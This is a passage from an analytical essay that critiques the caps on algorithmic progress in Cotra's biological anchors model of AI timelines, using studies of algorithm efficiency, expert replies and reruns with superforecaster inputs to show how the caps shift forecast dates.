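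Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, studied how often such replacements happen. They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if it made the worst-case number of steps grow more slowly with problem size. The table compares the hypothetical replacement with their results for the median family.

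| Problem size n | Steps with n² | Steps with n log₂ n | Saving | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e4 | 100-fold | 6% |
| 1e6 | 1e12 | 2e7 | 50,000-fold | 15% |
| 1e9 | 1e18 | 3e10 | 33 million-fold | 28% |

Algorithms for nearest-neighbour search, the task of finding the stored item most similar to a given one, improved 15-fold in total for a hundred items and about 4 million-fold for a hundred million. The share of algorithm families that had improved faster than computer chips also rose with problem size, from 18% at n = 1e3 to 43% at n = 1e9.

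This pattern could apply to the neural network anchors, because horizon length acts like a problem size. In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon. If someone found a method whose compute grew only with the square root of the horizon, it would save about 0.8 OOM at the short-horizon median, 2.3 at the medium and 3.8 at the long. Nobody has such a method, but the example shows how a single discovery could save more orders of magnitude under an anchor that requires more compute, even if 2020 methods are no cruder there.

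But a large problem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems, and Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of them may already have reached the mathematical optimum. Sorting by comparing pairs of items is the classic example. Any such method provably needs at least about n log₂ n comparisons to sort n items in the worst case. For a billion items that is roughly 28 billion comparisons, and merge sort, a method from the 1940s, comes within 2% of it. Sorting a trillion items takes about 1,300 times as many comparisons but leaves no more room to improve.

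At the other extreme, 14% of the families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with one whose running time grew much more slowly. Gains tended to come in rare, large jumps. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm, and the share that improved in a given decade fell after the 1970s.

Sherry and Thompson's results support the order of the caps if a higher anchor means the same inefficient method on a larger problem, but not if it means a problem already near its lower bound. They are also weak evidence for the sizes of the caps. Compounded over 75 years, the median rates in the table come to 1.9, 4.6 and 8 OOM, a range that happens to include all the caps, but nobody knows what value of n corresponds to training a transformative model. The study also covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee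 the right answer. Training a neural network is an approximate search with no such guarantee, and no one has proved a useful lower bound on the computation it requires.

### Evidence from language models

More direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of which inventions reduced the computation needed to train language models. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total reduction of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computation each version of a model needed to reach the same performance, and whether the savings changed with the size of the training run.

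The researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, and removed or replaced its newer components one at a time. Most of these components had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. If the possible savings on evolution overlap in the same way, the estimate of 9 orders of magnitude from smaller populations, cleaner tests and shorter feedback is too high.

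They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew in larger runs. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. At a higher level, which takes more computation to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The other saving that grew with scale came from dividing computation differently between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older recommendation wastes little computation in small runs, but the waste increases as runs grow.

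Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the new balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs, they estimate that all the innovations of the period improved efficiency by less than a factor of 100.

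This supports the order of the caps and partly avoids the objection about hard problems, because a higher anchor means a larger training run whatever the reason. If improvements save proportionally more in larger runs, they reduce an anchor at 1e41 FLOP by a larger factor than one at 1e28, even if the extra computation is needed because the task is hard. To produce the caps by itself, this effect would have to multiply the total saving by about 1.7 for every tenfold increase in computation, which compounds to 3 OOM over the 13 OOM between the two anchors.

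The experiments can't confirm a number like that at the scale of the anchors. The largest model had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the fitted trends begin at training runs of 1e16 FLOP, 12 OOM below the lifetime median. The figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations. Other researchers have found that changing the architecture makes little difference to how performance improves with scale, although one study of speech found the same advantage for Transformers over LSTMs.

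The size of the effect also depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked the main improvements made since 2017, and the modern version's advantage stayed about the same at every scale they tested. Only the comparison with the LSTM showed a widening gap between architectures. The caps count progress from 2020, when the largest language models were already Transformers, so the 2020 requirement already included the biggest saving that grows with scale. The better balance between model size and data came later, and at 2023 scale it was worth a factor of 3.7, or just under 0.6 OOM. For scale to justify the evolution anchor's extra 3 OOM, researchers would have to find at least one more change as important as the Transformer.

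## Should all six hypotheses end at the same minimum cost?

The minimum compute needed to train a transformative model doesn't depend on how efficient 2020 methods were. If each cap measured how far 2020 methods were from that minimum, all six anchors would end at the same value. In Cotra's model they end anywhere from 1e26 to 1e36 FLOP, so at least five of the six caps must measure something else.

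The caps reduce the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians only from 13 orders of magnitude (OOM) to 10, and the gaps between the lifetime anchor and the anchors in between shrink no more than that. The long-horizon network starts 10 OOM above the lifetime anchor and ends 8 OOM above it. The short-horizon network has the same cap as the lifetime anchor, so it stays 3 OOM above it throughout.

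The table shows how large each anchor's cap would have to be for all of them to end at the lifetime anchor's floor of 1e26 FLOP. The last column shows when each anchor would reach that floor if progress started in 2025 and followed Cotra's halving time.

| Anchor | Cotra's cap (OOM) | Cap for a floor of 1e26 (OOM) | Year it would reach 1e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 | 2 | 2048 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 2 | 5 | 2075 |
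| Genome | 3 | 7.5 | 2100 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 | 8.5 | 2081 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 4 | 12 | 2105 |
| Evolution | 5 | 15 | 2125 |

Even a shared floor of 1e26 FLOP is cautious, since it is 100 times the raw count for a human brain (1e24). Lowering the floor to 1e24 would add another 2 OOM to every cap in the third column.

These are only the medians. Cotra notes that the required computation may fall below 1e23 FLOP in later years, though she ruled that out for 2020. With a cap of 2 OOM, the bottom of the lifetime distribution moves from 1e23 to 1e21, a thousandth of what a brain uses by the age of 32. So the model allows for learners more efficient than the brain, but the distributions stay as far apart as their medians.

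### Could the minimum itself be higher?

One reply is that the anchors are rival hypotheses, so nobody has to believe in six different minimums at once. If the evolution anchor turned out to be right, that would mean the problem is harder than most people thought, and even the most efficient possible method would probably need more compute.

The minimum may differ between hypotheses, but the human brain limits how high it could be. A person's brain uses about 1e24 FLOP from birth to peak productivity, starting from a genome of 7.5e8 bytes. A program that started with the same built-in structure and learned equally well could be trained with 1e24 FLOP. This training method is possible regardless of which anchor gives the correct estimate for 2020.

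The figure could be too low if the brain computes more than Carlsmith estimated. The top of his range was 1e17 FLOP per second, which would make a lifetime's computation 1e26 FLOP. A lifetime's computation would reach the evolution floor of 1e36 FLOP only if the brain ran at 1e27 FLOP per second, ten billion times the top of his range.

This argument is weak because it ignores the compute needed to find the genome. Evolution used about 1e41 FLOP to find it, and researchers don't know how to write down what it contains. The lifetime count measures the compute used to run a learning process that already works, while the evolution count measures the compute used to find one by blind search. Researchers who knew the right starting structure would need roughly the lifetime amount, but if they had to search for it, they could need much more.

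The minimum compute required is probably around 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP or below under all six hypotheses. Setting the minimums 10 orders of magnitude apart is justified only if researchers won't find the efficient methods.

### What is possible and what researchers find by 2100

A second reply is that the caps only cover progress up to 2100. All six hypotheses may share one minimum, but if the evolution anchor is right, researchers start much further from it and don't reach it by then.

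The last column of the table quantifies this. A halving every two years gives 11.3 OOM of progress over 75 years. At the end of the century, the long-horizon network would still be 0.7 OOM above 1e26 FLOP, and the evolution anchor 3.7 OOM above it. The other four anchors would reach 1e26 by about 2100. The limited time available can therefore explain less than 4 of the 10 OOM between the lowest and highest floors, at least at the speeds Cotra chose.

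If algorithmic progress continues at a constant speed, the evolution anchor reaches its cap in about 2058, with 42 years of the century left. Defending the cap requires a reason why progress would nearly stop while the requirement is still 12 orders of magnitude above what a brain uses. It isn't enough that progress is slow, because the halving time already accounts for that.

Researchers might exhaust a family of methods. For example, they could get gradient descent on large networks to use 100,000 times less compute, then run out of ideas for improving it and find nothing better for the rest of the century. This seems possible, and it would justify a cap on improvements to that family, but it would justify a cap on all algorithmic progress only if nobody switched to another family in those 42 years.

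### How the spreadsheet handles breakthroughs

The caps leave out breakthroughs. The spreadsheet can represent breakthroughs only in two rows, one for 2025 and one for 2100, that give the probability that none of the six anchors is enough.

Cotra thought 25% would be as defensible as her own 10%, but didn't see how anyone could argue for 50% or more. In her text, she rules out TAI this century in those cases, but the copy of the spreadsheet that Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute filled in is less strict, using 10% in 2025 and 3% in 2100. Their tournament questions covered hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, so the 3% presumably comes from Cotra as well.

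A fall from 10% to 3% means that if no anchor was enough at the start, there is a 70% chance that one of them is enough by 2100. The spreadsheet uses one set of weights for the six anchors for the whole period, so the 7 percentage points are presumably spread across them in proportion to those weights. Anchors that require no more compute than the medium-horizon network have 65 of the 90 points of weight, or 72%.

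Oddly, this means that researchers who start with a harder problem can end up needing less computation. Suppose that even the evolution anchor's computation wasn't enough at the start. The spreadsheet then gives about a 50% chance (70% of 72%) that by 2100 the medium-horizon anchor, or one requiring less computation, applies. If the evolution anchor's computation was just enough at the start, that chance is zero, because algorithms can lower the requirement by at most 5 OOM.

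I don't think anyone would defend this as a forecast. It happens because the two rows allow a breakthrough to move probability into the group of six anchors, but no row allows it to move probability between anchors.

### From evolution towards childhood

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expected discoveries of just this kind. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021), he argues with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander reviews the dialogue and the replies to it in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

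Yudkowsky doubted that the people who build the first human-level AI would carry out Cotra's training run with less computation. He expected them to do something else that used computation differently. He compared the anchors to a forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts.

He also applied the model to past progress. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the techniques of 2006, when researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks with many layers, should then have matched any AI system of 2021 with 50 times the computation. Likewise, a network from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the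 computation.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the Transformer had a 77-fold advantage in 2017, which suggests that he was right to find the GPT-2 figure too low. But a 77-fold advantage is within the smallest of Cotra's caps, and Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate for 2023 exceeds only the lifetime and short-horizon caps. This example supports a faster rate of progress much better than it supports a jump of 10 OOM.

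How much a new method saves also depends on the target level of performance. *Biological Anchors* quotes Paul Christiano's comparison of a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the computer chess world championship in 1995. With modern algorithms, a team could have won that championship with about 50 times less computation, while better hardware would have saved far more than a factor of 1,000. But software mattered much more for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs basically couldn't reach that level with any amount of computation.

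Under each of the six anchors, 2020 methods could produce a transformative model with some amount of compute, so the 50-fold saving is the closer comparison for the caps. If none of those amounts is enough, the case may be more like the 2015 chess programs, where the old method never reaches the target and the saving from a new method therefore has no particular upper limit.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent objects that a new approach could just as well need more computation. Earlier forecasters had underestimated how much would be needed. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and he was roughly right about how fast computers would be.

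Yudkowsky answered that Moravec had left out training. He thought the computation needed for training should be somewhere between that of evolution, where blind chance eventually finds something good, and that of childhood, where an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of each experience. He expected new paradigms to move AI from processes like evolution towards processes like childhood, and so to reduce the total computation needed.

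In Cotra's terms, that is a move from the evolution anchor towards the lifetime anchor. Their medians are 13 OOM apart, so a discovery that covered 40% of the distance would use up the whole evolution cap, and one that covered half would exceed it by 1.5 OOM.

Cotra's draft describes two ways the lifetime anchor hypothesis could be right. The model might be much smaller than a brain, running at 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, and learn from feedback every 1 to 10 seconds. Or researchers might get a brain-sized model to learn from far fewer examples than current trends imply, within about two to five years of trying. She thought both unlikely, and knew of no plausible way to reduce the number of examples that much so quickly.

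The time limit matters a lot here. If researchers need 40 years for that improvement instead of five, then some higher anchor was right about 2020, but the same discovery still lowers the requirement to the lifetime anchor's range in 2060. The lifetime median is 10 OOM below the long-horizon median, while the long-horizon cap allows a fall of only 4 OOM.

Something similar is true of the genome anchor. Cotra doubted it partly because researchers might first have to understand how the genome codes for brain development. Biologists could still work that out by 2070. If that understanding let researchers train with the genome anchor's median compute instead of the long-horizon median, it would save about 4.5 OOM, slightly more than the long-horizon cap allows for all progress.

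### Karnofsky's reply that the model sets bounds

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of these criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the model "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly won't. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually become broader, with no single training run that produces everything. He also wrote that the model essentially leaves out the possibility of a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that would make the huge amount of trial and error unnecessary.

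Karnofsky still found the model useful for setting rough limits on the date. It implies that by 2060 someone could afford some of the largest training runs anyone can imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to find better methods. He would be mildly surprised if TAI hadn't arrived by then, which he translated into a 50% chance of TAI by 2060. He put the chance by 2100 at about two in three.

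If the model only sets bounds, the six minimum costs don't have to be equal. Each is what training would still cost if its anchor were right and nobody found a fundamentally better approach. A high minimum is a cautious assumption, because a breakthrough would only make TAI arrive earlier.

I think this is the best defence of the unequal floors, but it limits how they can be used. According to *Biological Anchors*, Cotra considered treating the single large training run as an upper bound but settled on using it as a central estimate. A central estimate has to include the chance that someone finds an approach that needs less compute. Cotra expected the model to underestimate the chance of TAI in the long run, for instance in 2075, because by then researchers would probably have found an entirely different path. At a constant rate of progress, all six anchors would have reached their caps by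 2075. So she allowed for new approaches in her judgement about the final date rather than in the caps.

Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to take over too soon. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade. Paradigms may have changed more often before 2012, but probably because the field was making less progress. He wouldn't have bet on AI software becoming more than 100 times as efficient as the human brain in the coming decades, whatever might be possible in principle.

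That last doubt does little to justify the higher caps. A floor of 1e36 FLOP is 12 orders of magnitude above a brain's lifetime of computation, so researchers could reduce the requirement far below that floor without coming close to the brain's efficiency, let alone exceeding it by a factor of 100.

So far Karnofsky has been closer to the truth about paradigms. Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that nothing had happened on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. The biggest change was that models began to use extra computation while answering, from around 2024, which Alexander didn't count as a new paradigm. He did think Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI before 2050, since it would come early if either deep learning or a replacement worked quickly. But a few years without a new paradigm is weak evidence about a cap that has to hold until 2100.

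### Can a fixed cap represent a move between anchors?

A larger cap is a poor substitute for a possible breakthrough. Suppose the evolution anchor is right, and there is a 20% chance that by 2100 someone finds a method that brings the requirement down to the lifetime floor. The requirement in 2100 is then 1e36 FLOP with 80% probability and 1e26 with 20%. The average improvement is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 OOM.

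A cap of 7 would give a floor of 1e34 FLOP, which is 100 times too low if nobody finds the method and 100 million times too high if somebody does.

Letting the weights change over time would be more accurate. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so in this example 2 percentage points would move to the lifetime anchor by 2100. The evolution anchor would end at 8% and the lifetime anchor at 7%, and both could keep their caps for steady progress. Cotra's definitions allow this, because any training run that uses the amount of computation an anchor predicts counts as that anchor being correct, whatever the method.

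The closest thing in the spreadsheet is a row that raises or lowers each anchor's starting requirement, but that change applies from 2025, decades before the discovery. A user could split the century into two periods with different weights, but would have to choose the date of the discovery in advance.

Changing the weights would also require someone to estimate how likely each move between anchors is and when it might happen. There is no data on moves of 10 OOM in the training of transformative models, so these estimates would be at least as uncertain as the caps. But fixing the weights already assigns every move between anchors a probability of zero.

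## How the caps change the forecast dates

A cap can delay an anchor's date only if algorithmic progress reaches the cap before the training run becomes affordable. With Cotra's inputs, this is true of the medians for only two of the six anchors, the long-horizon network and evolution. The other four become affordable while algorithms are still improving.

### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon network has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. In 2025 a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP and the largest training run costs $1 billion, which gives

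affordable computation = 4e17 × 1e9 = 4e26 FLOP.

The median requirement is 3e34 FLOP, or 7.9 OOM more. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which closes 0.12 OOM of that gap each year. Spending doubles every two years and algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two years, so each closes another 0.15 OOM a year. At the combined rate of 0.42 OOM a year, the gap would close in just under 19 years.

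Spending can't quite grow at that pace for so long, because it reaches the ceiling of 1% of GDP in 2042. That ceiling will be roughly $400 billion if American GDP, about $24 trillion in 2025, grows at 3% a year. About 0.6 OOM of the gap remains at that point. Spending then grows by only 3% a year, so the gap closes at 0.28 OOM a year and the median requirement becomes affordable two years later, in 2044.

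By the forecast date, algorithmic progress has contributed 2.9 orders of magnitude, just under the cap of 3. At this speed it would reach the cap about seven months later, so the cap does not change that date.

The computation a project can afford grows much more slowly later in the century. It rises tenfold every 3.7 years until 2042, then every 7.5 years until 2078, when computation per dollar reaches its own cap of 1e24 FLOP. After that, only GDP growth increases what a project can afford, and a tenfold rise would take 78 years. A project could afford about 1.2e36 FLOP in 2078 and only 2.2e36 in 2100.

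### Dates with and without the caps

The table below applies the same calculation to all six medians. The second column shows how much algorithmic progress each anchor needs before its training run becomes affordable, if nothing stops the halving. A cap matters when it is smaller than that number. The last column uses the illustrative smooth curve from the discussion of the caps' shape.

| Anchor | Progress needed (OOM) | Cap (OOM) | Date without cap | Date with cap, constant speed | Date with cap, smooth curve |
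|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 0.3 | 2 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 1.2 | 2 | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 |
| Genome | 1.9 | 3 | 2044 | 2044 | 2045 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2.9 | 3 | 2044 | 2044 | 2048 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 4.8 | 4 | 2057 | 2063 | 2065 |
| Evolution | 6.4 | 5 | 2067 | 2078 | 2089 |

The long-horizon network needs 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) more algorithmic progress than its cap allows. Cheaper hardware and higher spending have to make up the difference. They take 7.5 years per OOM in that period, so the cap delays the forecast date by six years. The evolution anchor is 1.4 OOM short, which delays its date by ten or eleven years.

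With no algorithmic progress, the lifetime anchor's median would become affordable in 2030 instead of 2029. But the long-horizon and evolution medians would remain unaffordable through 2100 if algorithms stopped improving in 2025.

If all six anchors had a floor of 1e26 FLOP, the constant-speed dates would be the same as with no caps. A project can already afford 4e26 FLOP in 2025, so every anchor would become affordable before reaching that floor. Cotra's floors span 10 OOM, but only those of the two highest anchors therefore affect these dates.

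### Why the smooth curve gives later dates

With a constant speed, the evolution median becomes affordable in 2078, about half a year before computation stops getting cheaper. A cap of 4.5 OOM instead of 5 would keep it unaffordable for the rest of the century, while a cap of 5.5 OOM would bring the date forward only to 2074.

Under the smooth curve, the requirement does not become affordable in that window. By 2078, algorithmic progress has reached about 4.6 of the 5 OOM, so the requirement is still twice what a project can afford. Closing that gap takes until 2089, because GDP grows by only 3% a year and the last few tenths of an OOM of algorithmic progress arrive very slowly. In the 2030s, falling prices and rising spending would have closed a gap of the same size in little more than a year.

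On Cotra's chart, the evolution anchor reaches 50% probability around 2090 and stays near 50% afterward, which fits the smooth curve much better than the version with a corner. The fit isn't perfect, because the other five anchors reach 50% by about 2060 on the chart, whereas the calculation gives 2065 for the long-horizon network.

The smooth curve delays the medium-horizon network's median from 2044 to 2048 because progress slows well before reaching the cap, even though this network never needed more progress than its cap allows. The length of the delay depends on how early the slowdown starts, and Cotra had no data on that.

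### Giving every anchor the same cap

If the caps were equal, which dates would change? At constant speed, the medians become affordable in these years:

| Anchor | Cotra's caps | 2 OOM for all | 3 OOM for all | 5 OOM for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 | 2037 |
| Genome | 2044 | 2044 | 2044 | 2044 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2044 | 2051 | 2044 | 2044 |
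| Long-horizon neural network | 2063 | 2078 | 2070 | 2057 |
| Evolution | 2078 | After 2100 | After 2100 | 2078 |

Raising every cap to 5 OOM changes only the date for the long-horizon network. Lowering every cap to 2 OOM delays the medium-horizon network by seven years and the long-horizon network by fifteen, and the evolution median is not reached this century.

Cotra's argument for giving the anchors separate caps concerned the low end of the range. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her using the lifetime anchor as an example of a hypothesis with little room left to improve. But any cap above 0.3 OOM gives the same date for that anchor's median, so her argument supports low caps where they make no difference to the date. The forecast depends on how much higher the caps should be for the anchors at the top of the range.

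### From six dates to one forecast

The medians leave out the large spread within each anchor. If the medium-horizon anchor is right but the requirement is 1e37 FLOP instead of 3e34, the training run becomes affordable in 2053 without a cap and in 2063 with one. So even a cap that doesn't affect an anchor's median can delay the dates for the upper part of its distribution.

A simple stand-in for Cotra's model can take this into account. It gives each anchor a bell-shaped distribution on the logarithmic scale, centred on its 2020 median with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and combines these distributions using her weights and the smooth curve. The standard deviation was chosen freely to make the results fit the original's. The stand-in ignores her adjustments for low requirements and any shrinking of the 10% chance that no anchor is enough. It gives an 8% chance that a transformative model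 is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Epoch AI lists about 8%, 47% and 78% for the original, with the same median.

Changing only the caps in this stand-in gives:

| Caps | Overall median | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, from 2 to 5 OOM | 2052 | 80% |
| 3 OOM for all | 2052 | 76% |
| 2 OOM for all | 2056 | 71% |
| 5 OOM for all | 2049 | 83% |
| None | 2048 | 90% |

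The row with 3 OOM for all anchors is the fairest test of whether the caps needed to be unequal, because 3 OOM is about the weighted average of Cotra's values. The median does not change. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 falls by 4 percentage points, because the tighter caps on the two highest anchors outweigh the small gain from looser caps on the lowest two.

Removing the caps altogether has a larger effect, but again mostly late in the century. It raises the probability of transformative AI by 2100 by 10 percentage points, and about four-fifths of that increase comes from the long-horizon and evolution anchors. The median moves only four years earlier, to 2048. Most of that shift comes from removing the gradual slowdown as progress nears the caps. If progress instead continued at its usual rate until it reached the caps and then stopped, the median would be 2049.

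This is because the median falls in 2052, when most of the requirements that have just become affordable are in the middle of the range and the highest anchors still contribute little to the forecast. Scott Alexander found in Astral Codex Ten that the model's estimates hardly change if we drop every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That is roughly the medium-horizon network, for which Cotra's cap is almost exactly as large as it needs to be.

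### What faster algorithms can and can't do

Caps also limit how much anyone can shorten the forecast by assuming faster progress. Suppose algorithmic progress reached its caps overnight in 2025. The lifetime median would be affordable immediately, the short-horizon median in 2034 instead of 2037, and the genome median in 2039 instead of 2044. The medium-horizon median would stay at 2044, because its floor of 3e31 FLOP doesn't become affordable any sooner. Compared with the constant-speed version, the long-horizon and evolution dates would also stay the same, at 2063 and 2078.

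In the stand-in, this overnight jump moves the overall median from 2052 to 2047. No halving time can make the median earlier than 2047 while the caps stay at Cotra's values.

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress would by itself have brought the model very close to a good forecast. That can be true only if the correction includes the caps. A user who entered a much faster halving time in the spreadsheet but left the row for maximum improvement unchanged would get a median in the late 2040s, well after the dates around 2030 that Alexander has in mind.

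Lowering the medium-horizon requirement for 2020 by 1 OOM brings its date forward from 2044 to 2041, whereas raising its cap by 1 OOM doesn't change the date if the speed of progress is held constant. A lower starting point lowers the requirement from the first year, and it also lowers the floor. Hadshar warns that the model is so sensitive to the starting requirements that, if they are low enough, the choice of hardware and spending trends no longer matters.

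### The superforecasters' rerun

The caps have little effect on Cotra's median partly because she expected hardware and spending to grow quickly. The rerun by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute shows how much the caps matter when both grow more slowly, using forecasts from superforecasters (tournament participants with outstanding track records). Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

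| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 7e17 |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2 years at first | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Caps | 2 to 5 OOM | 2 to 5 OOM |

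The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms but much more pessimistic about how much computation projects could afford after 2025. With their inputs, the largest training run in 2100 costs only about $17 billion, which buys about 4e33 FLOP, nearly 600 times less than with Cotra's inputs.

With these inputs the model gives a 3% chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100. Hadshar translates this into a median date for TAI of around 2090, 40 years later than the median Cotra gave in 2020. Inputs from the optimistic end of the superforecasters' ranges give a median of about 2065 and a 71% chance by 2100. Inputs from the pessimistic end give a median beyond 2100 and a 31% chance by 2100.

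At a halving time of 1.6 years, algorithms reach the caps after 11 to 27 years, and then the slow growth of affordable computation has to do all the remaining work. At constant speed, the medians become affordable in these years:

| Anchor | With Cotra's caps | Without caps |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2034 | 2034 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 2058 | 2044 |
| Genome | 2072 | 2052 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2081 | 2056 |
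| Long-horizon neural network | After 2100 | 2067 |
| Evolution | After 2100 | 2077 |

With these inputs, the caps delay five of the six anchors, and by decades instead of a few years. The medium-horizon network, whose cap has no effect under Cotra's inputs, is delayed by 25 years. Each OOM that algorithmic progress can't provide now takes just over nine years to make up with cheaper hardware and higher spending. Projects also start with less money, so they need more OOMs.

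The stand-in model gives a median of 2085 for this case, close to the published 2090. Removing the caps lowers the median to 2057 and raises the chance by 2100 from 64% to 90%. Without the caps, then, the superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress would have made up for most of their slower hardware and spending trends. Hadshar attributes most of the difference from Cotra's forecast to the price and spending trends, above all to the slow doubling of spending. That's correct for the model as Cotra built it, but these trends delay the forecast so much only because algorithms stop improving decades before most anchors become affordable.

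In the rerun, Hadshar also multiplied the superforecasters' halving times by 1.7, to imitate how Cotra had lengthened her own. This raised the median halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years but hardly changed the model's outputs, a further sign that the caps determine the forecast dates. If progress runs at a constant speed, the lifetime date moves three years later and the others stay the same. Without caps, the same slowdown would delay the medium-horizon median by ten years, from 2056 to 2066.

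That makes the check less reassuring than it looks. The forecast is robust only to uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress, and only if we trust the caps.

The rerun has other problems as a forecast. Hadshar noted in 2023 that the most expensive training run had already passed the superforecasters' figure for 2024. The superforecasters also did not endorse the result. When asked directly, they gave a median probability of 3.75% to TAI by 2070, which they defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous high by more than 15%, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the effect of the caps depends on the rest of the model.

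### Cotra's other versions and Hobbhahn's rerun

Cotra also made aggressive and conservative estimates. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, reports that essentially all of these give TAI a high probability this century. The caps should matter most for the conservative estimates, for the same reason as in the superforecasters' rerun. Cotra's conservative figure for the largest training run in 2025 was $300 million instead of $1 billion. Changing only that figure delays the medium-horizon median by about seven months, to 2045, when algorithms reach the 3 OOM cap for that horizon. If compute prices also fell more slowly, or spending grew more slowly, the cap would start to delay the median too.

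Marius Hobbhahn, who had objected to the model's fixed values, reran it in 2022 and got a median of about 2036. He shortened the halving time for algorithmic progress to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, slightly slowed the fall in the price of computation, to a halving every 2.8 years, and gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. He also assumed that a transformative model could run at about a third of the brain's speed, rather than Cotra's ten times. He presumably kept her caps, since he doesn't list them among his changes and tried to change as few parameters as possible.

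The medium-horizon median shows roughly how he got a date 16 years earlier without raising the caps. In Cotra's formula, a model that does fewer computations per second also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so lowering its speed by 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) cuts the training requirement by about 2.7 OOM. That cut and his price trend together bring the medium-horizon date forward from 2044 to 2038. A halving time of 1.45 years, the middle of his range, then brings it to 2036, when algorithmic progress has used about 2.3 of the 3 OOM the cap allows.

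If he had changed only the halving time, the date would have stayed at 2044. Algorithms would have reached the cap in 2039, but spending and hardware would not have reached the required level for another five years.

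## How much of each cap measured progress has already used

Cotra's halving times of 2 to 3.5 years imply that algorithms become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the real figure at 3.0 times a year. At that rate, progress would have reached the caps of 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) in about 2024, though they were meant to cover all progress until 2100.

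Alexander took his numbers from a 2025 report card by John Crox, which appears to be the essay *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Crox used Epoch AI's trend data to check a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's. Each year, training runs used four to five times as much computation and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Together, these gave about 12-fold annual growth in effective computation, compared with 2.5-fold under Davidson's settings.

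According to Alexander, Epoch's numbers move Davidson's date for human-level AI to 2030. By Crox's own account, the new trends alone move it only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's assumption that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the training compute needed to automate everything from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP.

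A more recent estimate, from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is higher still. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter but gives Ho's own views rather than Epoch's. His best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he warns that this guess could easily change. Most earlier estimates mainly reflect pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's also covers post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason.

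### When the caps would run out

At a constant rate,

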